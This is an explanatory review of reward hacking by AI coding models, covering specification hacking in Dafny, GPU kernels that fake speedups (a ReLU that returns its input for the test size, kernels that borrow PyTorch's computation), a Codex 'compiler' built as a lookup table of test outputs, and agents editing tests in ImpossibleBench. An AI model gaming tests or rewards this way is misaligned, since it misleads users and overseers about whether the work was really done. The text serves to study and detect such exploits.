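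Tan then read the logged answers to five test tasks. The programs had become short, and successive versions of the model repeated nearly the same text. One task, about packing cowbells, had the postcondition `result >= 0`, and the model answered `result := 0`. Another asked for the remaining area of a farm, and the model called a helper function in the specification that already computed it. Tan also found signs that the model was collecting the 0.1 points awarded for programs that compiled but did not verify.

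Tan classes both the cowbell and farm answers as specification hacking, but they would affect a user differently. The cowbell program is an exploit because it ignores the task and training rewarded it for doing so. The farm program returns the right area if the helper is right, so a user would have no complaint. The leak only prevents the task from measuring whether the model can work out the formula itself.

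The safeguard against altered specifications could not catch either answer, because it compares the specification in the answer with the one in the task, and both answers left the specification unchanged.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from exploits. Bursuc and colleagues inspected small samples of verified programs in three languages and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. A stricter review might find more. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every Dafny task in the collection for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source passed, though some of the others may have failed only because they were too easy.

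Tan trained the model again on tasks that passed this filter, drawn from the whole collection. The test reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The final figure is close to 0.1, the reward a model would earn if all its programs compiled and none verified. The 9.7% that the thesis abstract calls a verified pass rate is therefore better read as an upper limit on that rate.

The training method helps explain why progress was harder after filtering. It compares the eight answers to a task with one another and learns nothing if they all receive the same reward. If each answer verifies with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

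1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 99% for a task the model solves half the time and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. Removing the weak specifications made the reward more reliable but much rarer. Partial credit could still separate answers that compiled from those that did not, which would teach the model to write code that compiles.

In a further experiment, Tan used a larger model, allowed it four attempts with the verifier's error messages, and deducted half a point for changing the specification. The share of test tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1%. Because several things changed at once, the gain can't be attributed to any one of these measures. The error messages seem to have led to few repairs, since 87 of the 90 successes in the logged test runs came on the first attempt.

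### Rewarding a specification for what it rules out

Developers with working code may ask a model to write its specification. The model then determines what the verifier checks, and it can make the proof trivial by specifying too little. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a reward that measures how much a specification rules out.

They run the code on several inputs, record the outputs, and have a language model propose wrong outputs for the same inputs. A good specification should reject the wrong ones. One of their examples is a method that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Suppose a model proposes two specifications:

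- Specification A requires a non-empty list, and the result must be at least as large as every element.
- Specification B allows any list. The result must be at least as large as every element and, if the list is not empty, must also be one of the elements.

Both can pass Dafny's verifier, but they do not reject the same outputs:

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | A rejects it | B rejects it |
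|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | No | Yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | No | Yes |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty list | −1 | 99 | No | No |

An answer earns 0.05 for containing readable Dafny code, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 in proportion to the share of wrong outputs its specification rejects. Specification A would earn 0.625 and B 0.875. Narrowing the precondition does not help a model, because a specification that excludes an input counts as accepting every output for that input.

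An answer receives zero reward if it alters the code or uses `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a claim without proof. It also receives zero if its specification is trivial, such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Without this second rule, a trivial specification would score 0.50 for verifying, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed to verify would score only 0.20. If the rule covers only explicit forms, a disguised one such as `ensures m >= 0 || m < 0` could still score 0.50.

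On 232 long programs not used in training, with eight attempts each, the largest model's verification rate rose from 11.2% to 16.8%, and the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%. The paper presents these gains as relative improvements of 50% and 26%, though each is only 5.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1, a much larger general model, verified more programs (22.8%) and rejected slightly fewer wrong outputs (26.3%).

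Both parts of the reward mattered in tests with a smaller model. Without the points for verifying, its specifications rejected more wrong outputs (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but fewer of them verified than before reinforcement learning. Without the points for rejecting wrong outputs, the rejection rate fell to 19.1%. FormaRL's reward for Lean statements likewise needed both of its checks.

SpecRL can also produce a stronger specification than the human-written reference. In one example, a program searches a list for a name and reports whether it found a match. The reference specification requires only that a match exists whenever the program reports one, so a program that always answered "not found" would satisfy it. This specification rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs. SpecRL's specification also requires the program to report a match whenever one exists, and it rejected all 8.

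The wrong outputs count as wrong only because they differ from what the existing code produces. If the code has a bug, a specification that describes it precisely will get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure concerns how tightly a specification fits the program, and it cannot recover intended behavior that is missing from the program.

### Asking whether a second output would pass

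Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, tests a specification without relying on a fixed list of wrong outputs. A specification is strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some input.

To prove that a specification is strong, DafnyCert writes a short program that calls the method twice on the same input, then has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. This works because Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's specification, not its code. With the first sorting specification, the proof would fail, since one call could return an empty list and the other a list of zeros. With the multiset condition added, the results must be equal, although Dafny might need help to prove it.

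The solver may miss a proof that exists, so a failed proof does not establish that the specification is weak. DafnyCert therefore also looks for a counterexample. It changes the method's code, keeps the versions that still verify, and runs them on many inputs until one gives a different output from the original.

One method in the study calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification requires only that the result not be negative. For a ladder whose single rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original method returns 462. An altered version that always returns 0 also verifies, so the specification is too weak to rule out a wrong answer.

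Silva and colleagues applied the test to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks. DafnyCert settled 91.3% of them automatically. The researchers and a Claude agent supplied evidence for the rest, and the same checking program accepted all of it. Of the specifications, 3,323 were weak and 587 were strong. In a sample with 431 weak specifications, replacing the whole method body with default values such as 0 exposed about 69% of them. The cowbell program used the same trick, so a model in training would not need much ingenuity to find it.

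The overall share of weak specifications (85%) is a poor estimate for specifications in general, because most of the methods come from VeriEquivBench, whose builders deliberately included incomplete specifications that would verify. The errors in the benchmarks' labels are more informative. Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. In the other benchmark, where people assigned the labels, 19 of the 185 specifications labelled strong were weak, or about 10%.

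### Testing code and specification against each other

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed a similar test, the equivalence score, in *VeriEquivBench*. Dafny must first prove that the code meets the specification, and then that the specification allows only the output the code returns. If the postcondition for a binary search requires only that the returned position is between −1 and the length of the list, a method that always returns −1 ("not found") would pass the first proof. It would fail the second, because many other positions also satisfy the specification.

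Both proofs succeeded for 76.2%, 61.3% and 43.1% of the programs in three older benchmarks. These figures probably understate the quality of the specifications, because the second proof can fail for technical reasons. In Silva and colleagues' data, 453 of the 587 strong specifications passed this test.

The test offers less protection when a model writes both the code and the specification. If the method returns 0 and the specification requires 0, the two are equivalent even if the user asked for something else. Zeng and colleagues saw something similar on a set of new problems. GPT-5 had the highest equivalence rate, 2.65% with four attempts per problem, but its equivalent pairs often solved a simplified version of the task.

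They therefore add a second stage, semantic reconstruction, in which an LLM judge compares an English version of the specification with the request. Claude 4 Sonnet had solved 75.8% of an older and simpler benchmark, but it solved none of the new problems when both stages were required. These are 2025 models, so the scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The second stage is needed whatever the model, because neither proof uses the request.

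### Requests with several right answers

A specification that allows only one output can still require the wrong one. With the postcondition `r == []`, the sorting specification would be strong, and the program that returns an empty list would pass DafnyCert's test. Silva and colleagues found one human-labelled specification that allowed only one behaviour, and that behaviour did not match the task description.

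A faithful specification can also be rated as weak. Suppose a user asks for a list of employees sorted by age and does not mention ties. A faithful specification should then allow two employees of the same age to appear in either order. DafnyCert would classify that specification as weak. SpecRL could also penalize it, because the existing code produces only one of the orders and the tests might treat the other as wrong. Silva and colleagues therefore treat a weak rating as proof of a missing requirement only when the request determines a unique answer.

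DafnyCert's evidence is useful even for open-ended requests because it is a concrete input with two different outputs, which a user can compare without reading Dafny. An answer of 0 extra rungs for the tall ladder is obviously wrong, while listing two employees of the same age in a different order would not matter. Someone still has to decide which differences are acceptable, but a developer could then replace the requirement for identical outputs with a looser one, such as that both lists contain the same employees and show the same sequence of ages.

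### Faults in expert-written specifications

CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean, compares a model's specification with one written by an expert, which might seem to avoid these problems. The model has to prove that the two specifications are equivalent, then write a program and prove that it meets the expert's specification.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits CLEVER with three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The audit found faults in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. The merged list of faults came from the Claude agent's runs, but the other two agents independently found the reference specification at fault in nearly all of the same tasks.

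In more than half of the faulty references (48), the experts made mistakes when expressing the task in Lean. In 15 of them, the expert wrote "P and Q" where the task needed "if P, then Q", or made a similar slip. If P means that the input is valid, "P and Q" requires every input to be valid, so no program can meet the specification on an invalid one. Another 12 had missing brackets, which could make a requirement empty. In the other 21, the formal description did not match the task.

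Some of these faults make a correct program impossible to verify, and others let a wrong program pass verification. The agents wrote programs with valid proofs for 34, 33 and 24 of the 81 tasks with a faulty specification (one task beyond the 80 had a faulty helper function). These programs may still do what the description asks, but the proofs don't establish that. The Claude agent succeeded more often where the fault seemed to weaken the specification, on 13 of 17 such tasks compared with 21 of the other 64. Such faults are hard to notice because the proof succeeds. Comparing the reference specification with a second one, written from the description alone, exposed many more of them.

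Another 13 tasks had a sound reference, but the agents based their specifications on a different reasonable reading of the description. The readings typically differed on unusual inputs or on whether the order of a list matters. CLEVER's scoring counts a different reading as a failure, even though a user might have accepted either.

CLEVER's equivalence theorem counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either, because every program then fails both. The Claude agent proved two such equivalences. A benchmark could prevent this by also requiring a program that satisfies each specification.

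These problems have a large effect on the scores. The best agent solved 59 of the 161 tasks by CLEVER's own standard. The total was 151 when Sosso and colleagues instead counted programs that the same agent had proved correct against its own specifications, accepting any reasonable reading of the task description. That figure may be somewhat too high because the agent judged whether its own specifications were reasonable. Sosso and colleagues inspected those judgments, but CLEVER's developers reviewed only the faults in the benchmark.

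Expert-written Dafny specifications have similar problems. In a set of 50 programs, earlier reviewers had found that 10% of the reference specifications were incorrect, and Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

An expert's specification is therefore better treated as a second opinion than as ground truth. When it disagrees with a model's version, either could be wrong, or both could be acceptable. This matters even more in training, where a reward based on a faulty reference would teach the model to repeat the fault. Sosso and colleagues recommend testing references on many inputs and having an agent review them before release. Testing alone would probably not be enough, since an earlier study that used it flagged only 18 of CLEVER's tasks.

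## GPU kernels that pass numerical checks without doing the computation

A Dafny specification can misstate what the user wanted, so a valid proof may certify the wrong thing. Code for graphics processors (GPUs) mostly avoids this problem, because the request usually includes a slow program that already computes the right answer. The model only has to write a faster program with the same outputs, and an acceptance check can compare the outputs of the two programs. But the check can try only a limited number of inputs, so a program can pass and run much faster by doing only the work those inputs require.

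### How KernelBench scores a kernel

A GPU kernel is a small program that a GPU runs in many parallel threads. Neural networks use kernels to multiply matrices and apply simple functions to every number in a tensor, a large array of numbers. Fast kernels save a lot of computing time, but few programmers can write them.

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, published 250 tasks that test whether language models can. Each task contains a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. There are 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. The model writes a replacement for the reference program, and the benchmark scores it as follows:

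1. It generates five random inputs with the size and number format that the task prescribes.
2. It runs both programs on them and compares the outputs, allowing for small rounding differences.
3. If the outputs match, it times both programs. The speedup is the reference program's time divided by the replacement's.

The main score is

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (all tasks),

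so fast_1 is the share of tasks on which the model beats PyTorch.

The prompt also contains the code that generates the test inputs, because the best kernel depends on tensor size. This code normally draws random numbers between 0 and 1, so the model can infer that the inputs will never be negative.

### A ReLU that returns its input

One of the single operations is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. It turns −2, 0.5 and 3 into 0, 0.5 and 3. The test tensor has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, or about 1.6 billion numbers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, report that GPT-5.5 answered with a program that works like this:

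```python
def forward(self, x):
    if x.size(0) == 4096 and x.size(1) == 393216:
        return x
    return fast_relu.fast_relu_cuda(x)
```

If the tensor has the size used in the test, the program returns it unchanged. That is the correct answer when no number is negative, and the test inputs had no negative numbers, so the program passed. The benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup because the reference program has to read and write all 1.6 billion numbers, while this one returns the tensor without reading or writing any of them. When the researchers reversed the sign of the inputs, the program failed.

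They call this deliberate reward hacking. The condition matches the test tensor exactly, and the last line calls a working ReLU kernel. They think the model included that kernel to pass any check that used a different size.

The working kernel rules out the innocent explanation that the model did not know what ReLU does to negative numbers. Another innocent explanation, that the model treated the range of the inputs as part of the task, is harder to rule out. Ouyang and colleagues say the input code in the prompt specifies "the exact input tensors that the kernel needs to handle". If those tensors contain no negative numbers, returning the input is a valid simplification, and a cautious programmer might keep a general version for other cases.

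Some of GPT-5.5's other answers fit this explanation. In three tasks, the reference program always outputs zero. One of these programs replaces every positive number with zero and later does the same to every negative number. GPT-5.5's code for all three tasks just returns zeros, with speedups of 34 to 235 times. These answers are correct for every input, so the flaw is in the benchmark, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the tasks. A model that simplifies whatever the prompt allows would produce both the zeros and the ReLU shortcut.

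The weakness of this explanation is that the ReLU program checks only the tensor's size, whereas the shortcut requires that no number be negative. A tensor of the same size with negative numbers would silently get a wrong answer, which a programmer careful enough to keep a general version should have noticed. Checking the signs would take about as long as ReLU itself, so a safe version of the shortcut would be little or no faster. The size check makes more sense as a way of recognizing the test data, much as larger programs sometimes contain memorized test inputs.

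The program is therefore an exploit in the sense used here, since on the tested size it does nothing to distinguish ReLU from no operation at all. It is less certain that the model set out to cheat. One way to test this would be to keep the size in the prompt but state that the numbers can be negative. If the shortcut still appeared, the innocent explanation would fail. The published program also doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 behaves this way, because each model had five attempts per task and only the fastest correct one counted, so one shortcut among the five was enough to produce this result.

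### How much of the speedup survived

Researchers had found weaknesses in KernelBench's tests well before this. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues re-examined kernels from Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer and concluded that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. The benchmark had varied only the values in the tensors, so it accepted kernels that failed with other tensor sizes or memory layouts. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that Sakana AI's researchers corrected the system's average speedup from 3.13x to 1.49x after excluding tasks with known loopholes. These figures describe one system's kernels and an early version of KernelBench, whose developers have since released an update with more varied inputs.

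Zhang and colleagues made two main corrections of their own. They tested each kernel on the original inputs and on those inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. They also let the reference program use TF32, a fast hardware mode for matrix multiplication. The original comparison had left this mode off, so a model could appear to beat PyTorch just by turning it on.

With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which means that its correct kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the seven models did better:

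| Model | Average speedup | Correct | Faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% |

(The averages are geometric means over each model's own correct kernels, so they cover somewhat different tasks.)

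Most of GPT-5.5's drop came from the faster reference program. On sequences of operations, TF32 alone cut its average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the extra inputs lowered it only a little more, to 0.85. The extra inputs mattered more for single operations, where they lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17. The ReLU shortcut probably explains more than a third of that difference, because a single 374-fold speedup raises the geometric mean of 100 results by about 6%.

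The models may still be able to write fast kernels despite the corrected averages. In BF16, a less precise number format for which PyTorch already uses the fast hardware, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63x speedup on sequences of operations, though only 84.5% of its answers there were correct.

The researchers also counted how many of the 250 problems each correction affected. In 59 problems, the faster reference program cut at least one model's speedup by half or more, because the benchmark's original baseline was slow. In 35, at least one model produced an incorrect kernel that passed on the original inputs and failed on the new ones. The original inputs were too narrow to expose the error. Six problems belong to both groups.

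Not all of the 35 failures involve exploits. One GPT-5.5 kernel computes variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is correct in exact arithmetic and needs only one pass through the data, but it can lose most of its accuracy when the two numbers being subtracted are nearly equal. The rounding error was harmless on the original inputs but grew to 0.236 when they were three times as large. Human programmers also make this well-known mistake. The paper does not report how many of the failures were like this.

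Intent is also hard to judge among the kernels that passed every test. Two LLM judges read the 453 that were still faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. After a manual review, the researchers classed four as genuine hacks and two as legitimate. At least two of the four are doubtful:

- Kimi K2.6 had to average a function over a table with about a billion entries, in which each column has its own label. Its kernel used the label for the row instead. With random data, the two averages nearly coincide, so the kernel passed. But using the wrong label saves no work, so this looks like an ordinary indexing mistake.
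- GPT-5.5 had to compute running products, and its kernel stops once the product is exactly zero. For finite numbers this is correct, because the product can never become anything else. The result differs from PyTorch's only if an infinite or undefined value comes later.

The paper describes eight kernels, each flagged by only one judge, as incorrect simplifications that happened to stay within the tolerance. Four is therefore probably too high a count of exploits and too low a count of incorrect kernels.

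### Varying the values and the sizes

Zhang and colleagues changed the numbers in the test tensors but kept the sizes fixed, arguing that writing a kernel for one size is normal practice. If a loop always runs 64 times, for example, the compiler can unroll it and keep the intermediate results in fast memory. One kernel that relied on this was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Varying only the size would also have missed the ReLU shortcut, because the code runs the working kernel at any other size.

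Testing only fixed sizes, however, would miss many of the faults behind the 31-point overestimate. Whether a kernel that works for only one size is a silent failure depends on the request. A company that always runs the same network might want such a kernel, but a general library could not use it. The safest approach is to state which sizes the kernel must handle and test many different values at each.

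Newer work tests kernels on more varied inputs. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) combines different sizes, number formats and memory layouts, and a kernel has to pass every combination. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system that reruns promising kernels on extreme values and on sizes outside the benchmark's set. The system repeats the check with 16 random seeds before submitting a kernel.

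The new inputs also have to distinguish right from wrong programs. Zhu and colleagues had pointed out that if ReLU is tested only on random negative numbers, a program that returns only zeros would pass, because the correct output is always zero. Adding tests with positive numbers solves this only partly. In each of the four ReLU tests in KernelBench-Verified, all the numbers have the same sign, so a program could pass all four by returning the whole input if the first number is positive and all zeros if it is negative. That program would fail on a single tensor with both positive and negative numbers.

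Another option is to hide the input code from the model. When Zhang and colleagues did this for the four kernels they had classed as hacks, none of the faults reappeared. This does not show the faults were deliberate, because a new attempt might also avoid an accidental indexing mistake. Hiding the code requires someone to describe the inputs by hand for each task, so they did not do it for the whole benchmark.

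### Kernels that borrow the computation

Better test inputs cannot reveal that a program calls the original PyTorch operation instead of implementing the custom kernel the user asked for, because its outputs are correct for every input.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, encountered six versions of this while training GPT-5 with reinforcement learning to write kernels in Triton, a language based on Python. The first two columns of the table below follow their descriptions, and the other three are inferred from them.

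| Name | What is missing | Does the program refer to the kernel? | Does the kernel run? | Does disabling it change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | A custom kernel: the program calls the original operation | No | No | No |
| Forgotten kernel | A call to the kernel that the model wrote | No | No | No |
| Ghost optimization | A way to reach the kernel: it is in a branch that never runs | Yes | No | No |
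| Unused output | Any use of the kernel's result | Yes | Yes | No |
| Identity kernel | Work for the kernel to do: it copies a finished result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No-op kernel | Work for the kernel to do: it adds zero or multiplies by one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reward explains why such programs are attractive. A wrong answer earned 0, and a correct one earned

1 / (1 + e^−(s − 0.8)),

where s is the speedup over PyTorch's compiler. A program that only matches the compiler's speed earns about 0.55, and one that is twice as fast earns about 0.77. If calling the original operation gives a speedup of 1, an honest attempt at a kernel twice as fast pays better only if it succeeds more than about 72% of the time. Before training, GPT-5 wrote correct kernels on 43.7% of the test problems. Without extra checks, borrowing the computation would usually have been the better bet.

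Tehrani and colleagues used two filters. The first is a program that starts at the main part of the answer, follows every name it refers to, and sets the reward to zero if it never reaches a kernel. The table suggests that this should catch the baseline and forgotten kernels but miss the other four kinds. The second filter has to catch those, using GPT-5 itself to judge the code against a list of known tricks. Training raised the share of correct kernels to 77.0%. The paper does not report how often each trick occurred, so it is unclear how many cases the judge had to catch. A judge based on the same model as the one in training may also share its blind spots.

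Running the code gives stronger evidence than reading it. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recorded which Triton kernels actually ran and treated an answer as incorrect if none did. An earlier system only checked that the code contained Triton's kernel marker, and its model learned to write kernels without calling them. Training with the new system stopped improving after about 50 steps when the run-time check was left out. With the check, the share of hacked answers on sequences of operations fell from about 20% to 3%. The 3% figure may be too low if it comes from the same check, which would pass a kernel that runs but contributes nothing.

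Zang and colleagues run the program normally, then replace the custom kernel with one that does nothing and run it again. If the output is the same, the kernel did not contribute to it. This should also catch a kernel whose output is never used, but not one that copies a finished result, since disabling the copy changes the output. They therefore also search the code for forbidden calls to existing libraries and, on Nvidia hardware, inspect a log of what ran. Together, these checks stopped 13 submissions when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five.

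A kernel can also run and be used while doing almost none of the computation. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model's kernel accounted for only 0.014% of the GPU time because the model had replaced one trivial sum and left everything else to PyTorch. In a better answer to another task, the custom kernels took up 86.15% of the time. After the researchers added this share to the reward, more kernels achieved a speedup of at least 1.2. A very low share would expose most kernels that only copy data or add zero, but a high share is not a goal in itself, since a slow kernel also takes up a lot of time.

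Good kernels are often built from existing low-level components, so a ban on all borrowed code would go too far. *CANN Bench* (2026) allows these components inside a kernel but requires the measured work to come from the submitted kernel rather than a library version of the same operation. Some programs have also raised their scores by interfering with the timing or the test harness. Benchmark builders try to prevent this by isolating both from the program.

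### Testing inside a whole framework

A kernel can do all the required work, pass its tests and still make the system around it worse. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes 31 tasks from changes developers made to PyTorch and other software for running AI models. It puts each generated kernel into the original software and runs its unit tests. Where possible, it then measures the accuracy and speed of a complete AI model that uses the kernel.

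On average across five language models, 43.2% of the generated kernels passed all the unit tests, but only 18.7% also preserved the accuracy of the AI model that used them and came within 2% of the speed of the human-written version. More than half of the kernels that passed the unit tests failed a later check. Some of these were correct but slow, so the drop overstates how many incorrect kernels passed the tests. The percentages are also rough because there were only 31 tasks.

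Testing a kernel alone may not be enough. In one case, a generated kernel passed its unit tests but lowered an AI model's score on a set of mathematics problems. The human-written kernel added up a long list of numbers in a fixed order. The generated one split the list into parts, processed them in parallel and added each partial sum as soon as it was ready. Computers round after each addition, so the order slightly affects the result, and the output could change from run to run. The generated kernel also rounded its partial sums differently. The errors were tiny, but they accumulated over dozens of layers and thousands of generated words.

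A stricter tolerance in the unit tests would not necessarily solve this. The acceptable error depends on how many layers use the kernel and how long the AI model's answers are, which the kernel's author may not know. When Zhang and colleagues made their tolerance ten times stricter, the share of GPT-5.5's single operations counted as correct fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute such failures to harmless rounding differences in long sums.

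Testing a whole system would probably have exposed the ReLU shortcut as well, because the inputs to a ReLU in a real network are often negative. Whole-system testing is less suited to finding borrowed computation, which leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. It is also slower, and developers would still need the smaller tests to find the fault, because a drop in accuracy does not show which line of the kernel is wrong.

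## Software built to pass visible tests and judged by hidden ones

An expert can read most GPU kernels in full. But coding agents now also write compilers, databases and operating systems with tens of thousands of lines of code, and few developers will review that much, so they rely on tests instead. The agent usually works with the same tests, so passing them may show only that the program handles those cases. A common remedy is to write a second set of tests from the same specification, hide it from the agent, and run it on the finished program.

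### How SpecBench measures the gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a JSON parser with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest is an operating-system kernel with one of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent receives a written specification, starter code with empty functions, and an average of 59 visible tests that it can run while it works. Another 93 tests, on average, are hidden from the agent.

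Each visible test checks one feature. In the SQL database task, one test joins two tables, another groups rows and a third filters the groups. The held-out tests combine these features. For example, a single query joins employees to departments, groups the result by department and keeps only some of the groups. The specification requires such combinations, and a reference program passes every test in both suites.

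If s_visible and s_hidden are the shares of tests that a program passes, the gap is

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden.

The SQL task has 15 visible and 11 hidden tests. A program that passes all 15 visible tests but only 4 of the hidden ones has a gap of 100% − 36%, or 64 percentage points. Passing one more hidden test would cut the gap by 9 points, so the gap on a single task can be coarse.

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap. They argue that because the hidden tests add no requirements, a program that met the specification would pass both suites, so any difference between the two results shows that the agent optimized for the visible tests.

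### Visible scores near the ceiling

The study covers three coding agents: Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode running several other models. An outer program repeatedly prompts the agent for a revision and selects which version to build on. Zhao and colleagues compared three strategies for doing this. Linear always continues from the latest version and returns the last one. Autoresearch also follows a single line of revisions but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE explores a tree of versions and expands the most promising one.

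Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. No strategy reliably produced a smaller gap between the two than the others. Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Codex got its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, but OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

The worst gaps grow with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). That is a rise of about 50 points from the JSON parser to the operating-system kernel. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² of 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

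Giving the agents more steps did not close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. In an earlier version of the study, about speeding up GPU kernels, the gap between success rates on the visible measure and in real workloads also grew, from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 points at step 100. Asking the model to review its own history for signs of gaming lowered the hacking rate from 78.5% to about 60% at some settings but did not help at others. On a set of algorithm problems, one of the settings that had helped with kernels raised the hacking rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

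The most blatant gaming came in the C compiler task. Codex used GCC, an existing compiler, to get the outputs of the visible test programs and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The resulting "compiler" computes a fingerprint of the input program, looks it up in the table and emits code that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE ranks versions by their visible score, so it discarded the real compiler in favour of the table.

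### Whether the gap measures reward hacking

The table has a gap of 97 points and the real compiler a gap of 10, so Δ separates the exploit from the honest attempt here, but it does so less well in other cases. One SQL program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because it handled each feature in a separate piece of code. Its grouping code could not find columns that a join had created. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate reward hacking. When they classified the generated programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many more failures to combine features.

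Honest mistakes are enough to produce a large gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of features work alone, and that any two features work together 80% of the time. Visible tests then pass 98% of the time. A hidden test that combines three features needs all three to work, along with the three connections between them, so it passes with probability

0.98³ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.48.

The gap is 50 points, although nobody tailored the program to the tests. This kind of gap would tend to grow as a program gains features, because 10 features form 45 pairs and 40 features form 780.

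Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones despite nearly the same visible scores. They may game the tests more, or they may be worse at designing large programs. Both count as reward hacking under the definition of Δ. *ProgramBench* (2026) provides independent evidence that design was an obstacle. Models had to rebuild 200 existing programs from scratch, and the leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3.0% of the tasks.

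In one SpecBench experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of feature combinations to the visible suite and left the hidden suite unchanged. On the SQL task, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently combine features once a visible test required it. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the combinations in those tasks were simply hard to get right.

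A small gap can be misleading too, because a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero. Some of the generated C compilers got that score because they did not work at all.

The appendix applies the measure to a compiler that nobody had optimized for SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, and the developers tested it on GCC's "torture" suite, a collection of demanding C programs. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of the failures were invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The torture suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so it could not reveal these failures. Zhao and colleagues count the difference as reward hacking, but it looks more like an omission. The hidden score is also probably too high, because about half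 of the hidden tests (150 of 299) come from the torture suite, which this compiler passes in full. Without them, its hidden score would be about 66%.

A third suite could help separate the two explanations. It would contain new single-feature tests that the agent has never seen. If s_fresh is the share of these that a program passes, then

Δ = (s_visible − s_fresh) + (s_fresh − s_hidden).

The difference between a program's scores on the visible and fresh tests shows how closely it fits the tests it was built against, and the rest of Δ shows how badly its features work together. The lookup table would probably fail the fresh tests, while the SQL program would pass most of them. Without this split, Δ is a useful measure of how far a visible score overstates a program's quality, but not of how often agents cheat.

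### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* measures violations more directly by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. A language model edits the tests of existing problems so that they conflict with the written description. The one-off version changes a single expected value, so that in one problem the test requires 3 where the description implies 2. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer. The agent is told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass breaks the instructions.

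Some of the problems are real issues in open-source Python projects, taken from SWE-bench. For these, the researchers checked that the original fix and an empty change both failed the altered tests, and removed the 8.8% of one-off versions and 3.4% of conflicting versions where either passed. They could not run this check on the other problems, programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench, because LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions.

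GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 used more varied methods. In one task it created an object that counts as equal to any string and wrote in a comment that this would satisfy the tests, so it probably had not misunderstood the task.

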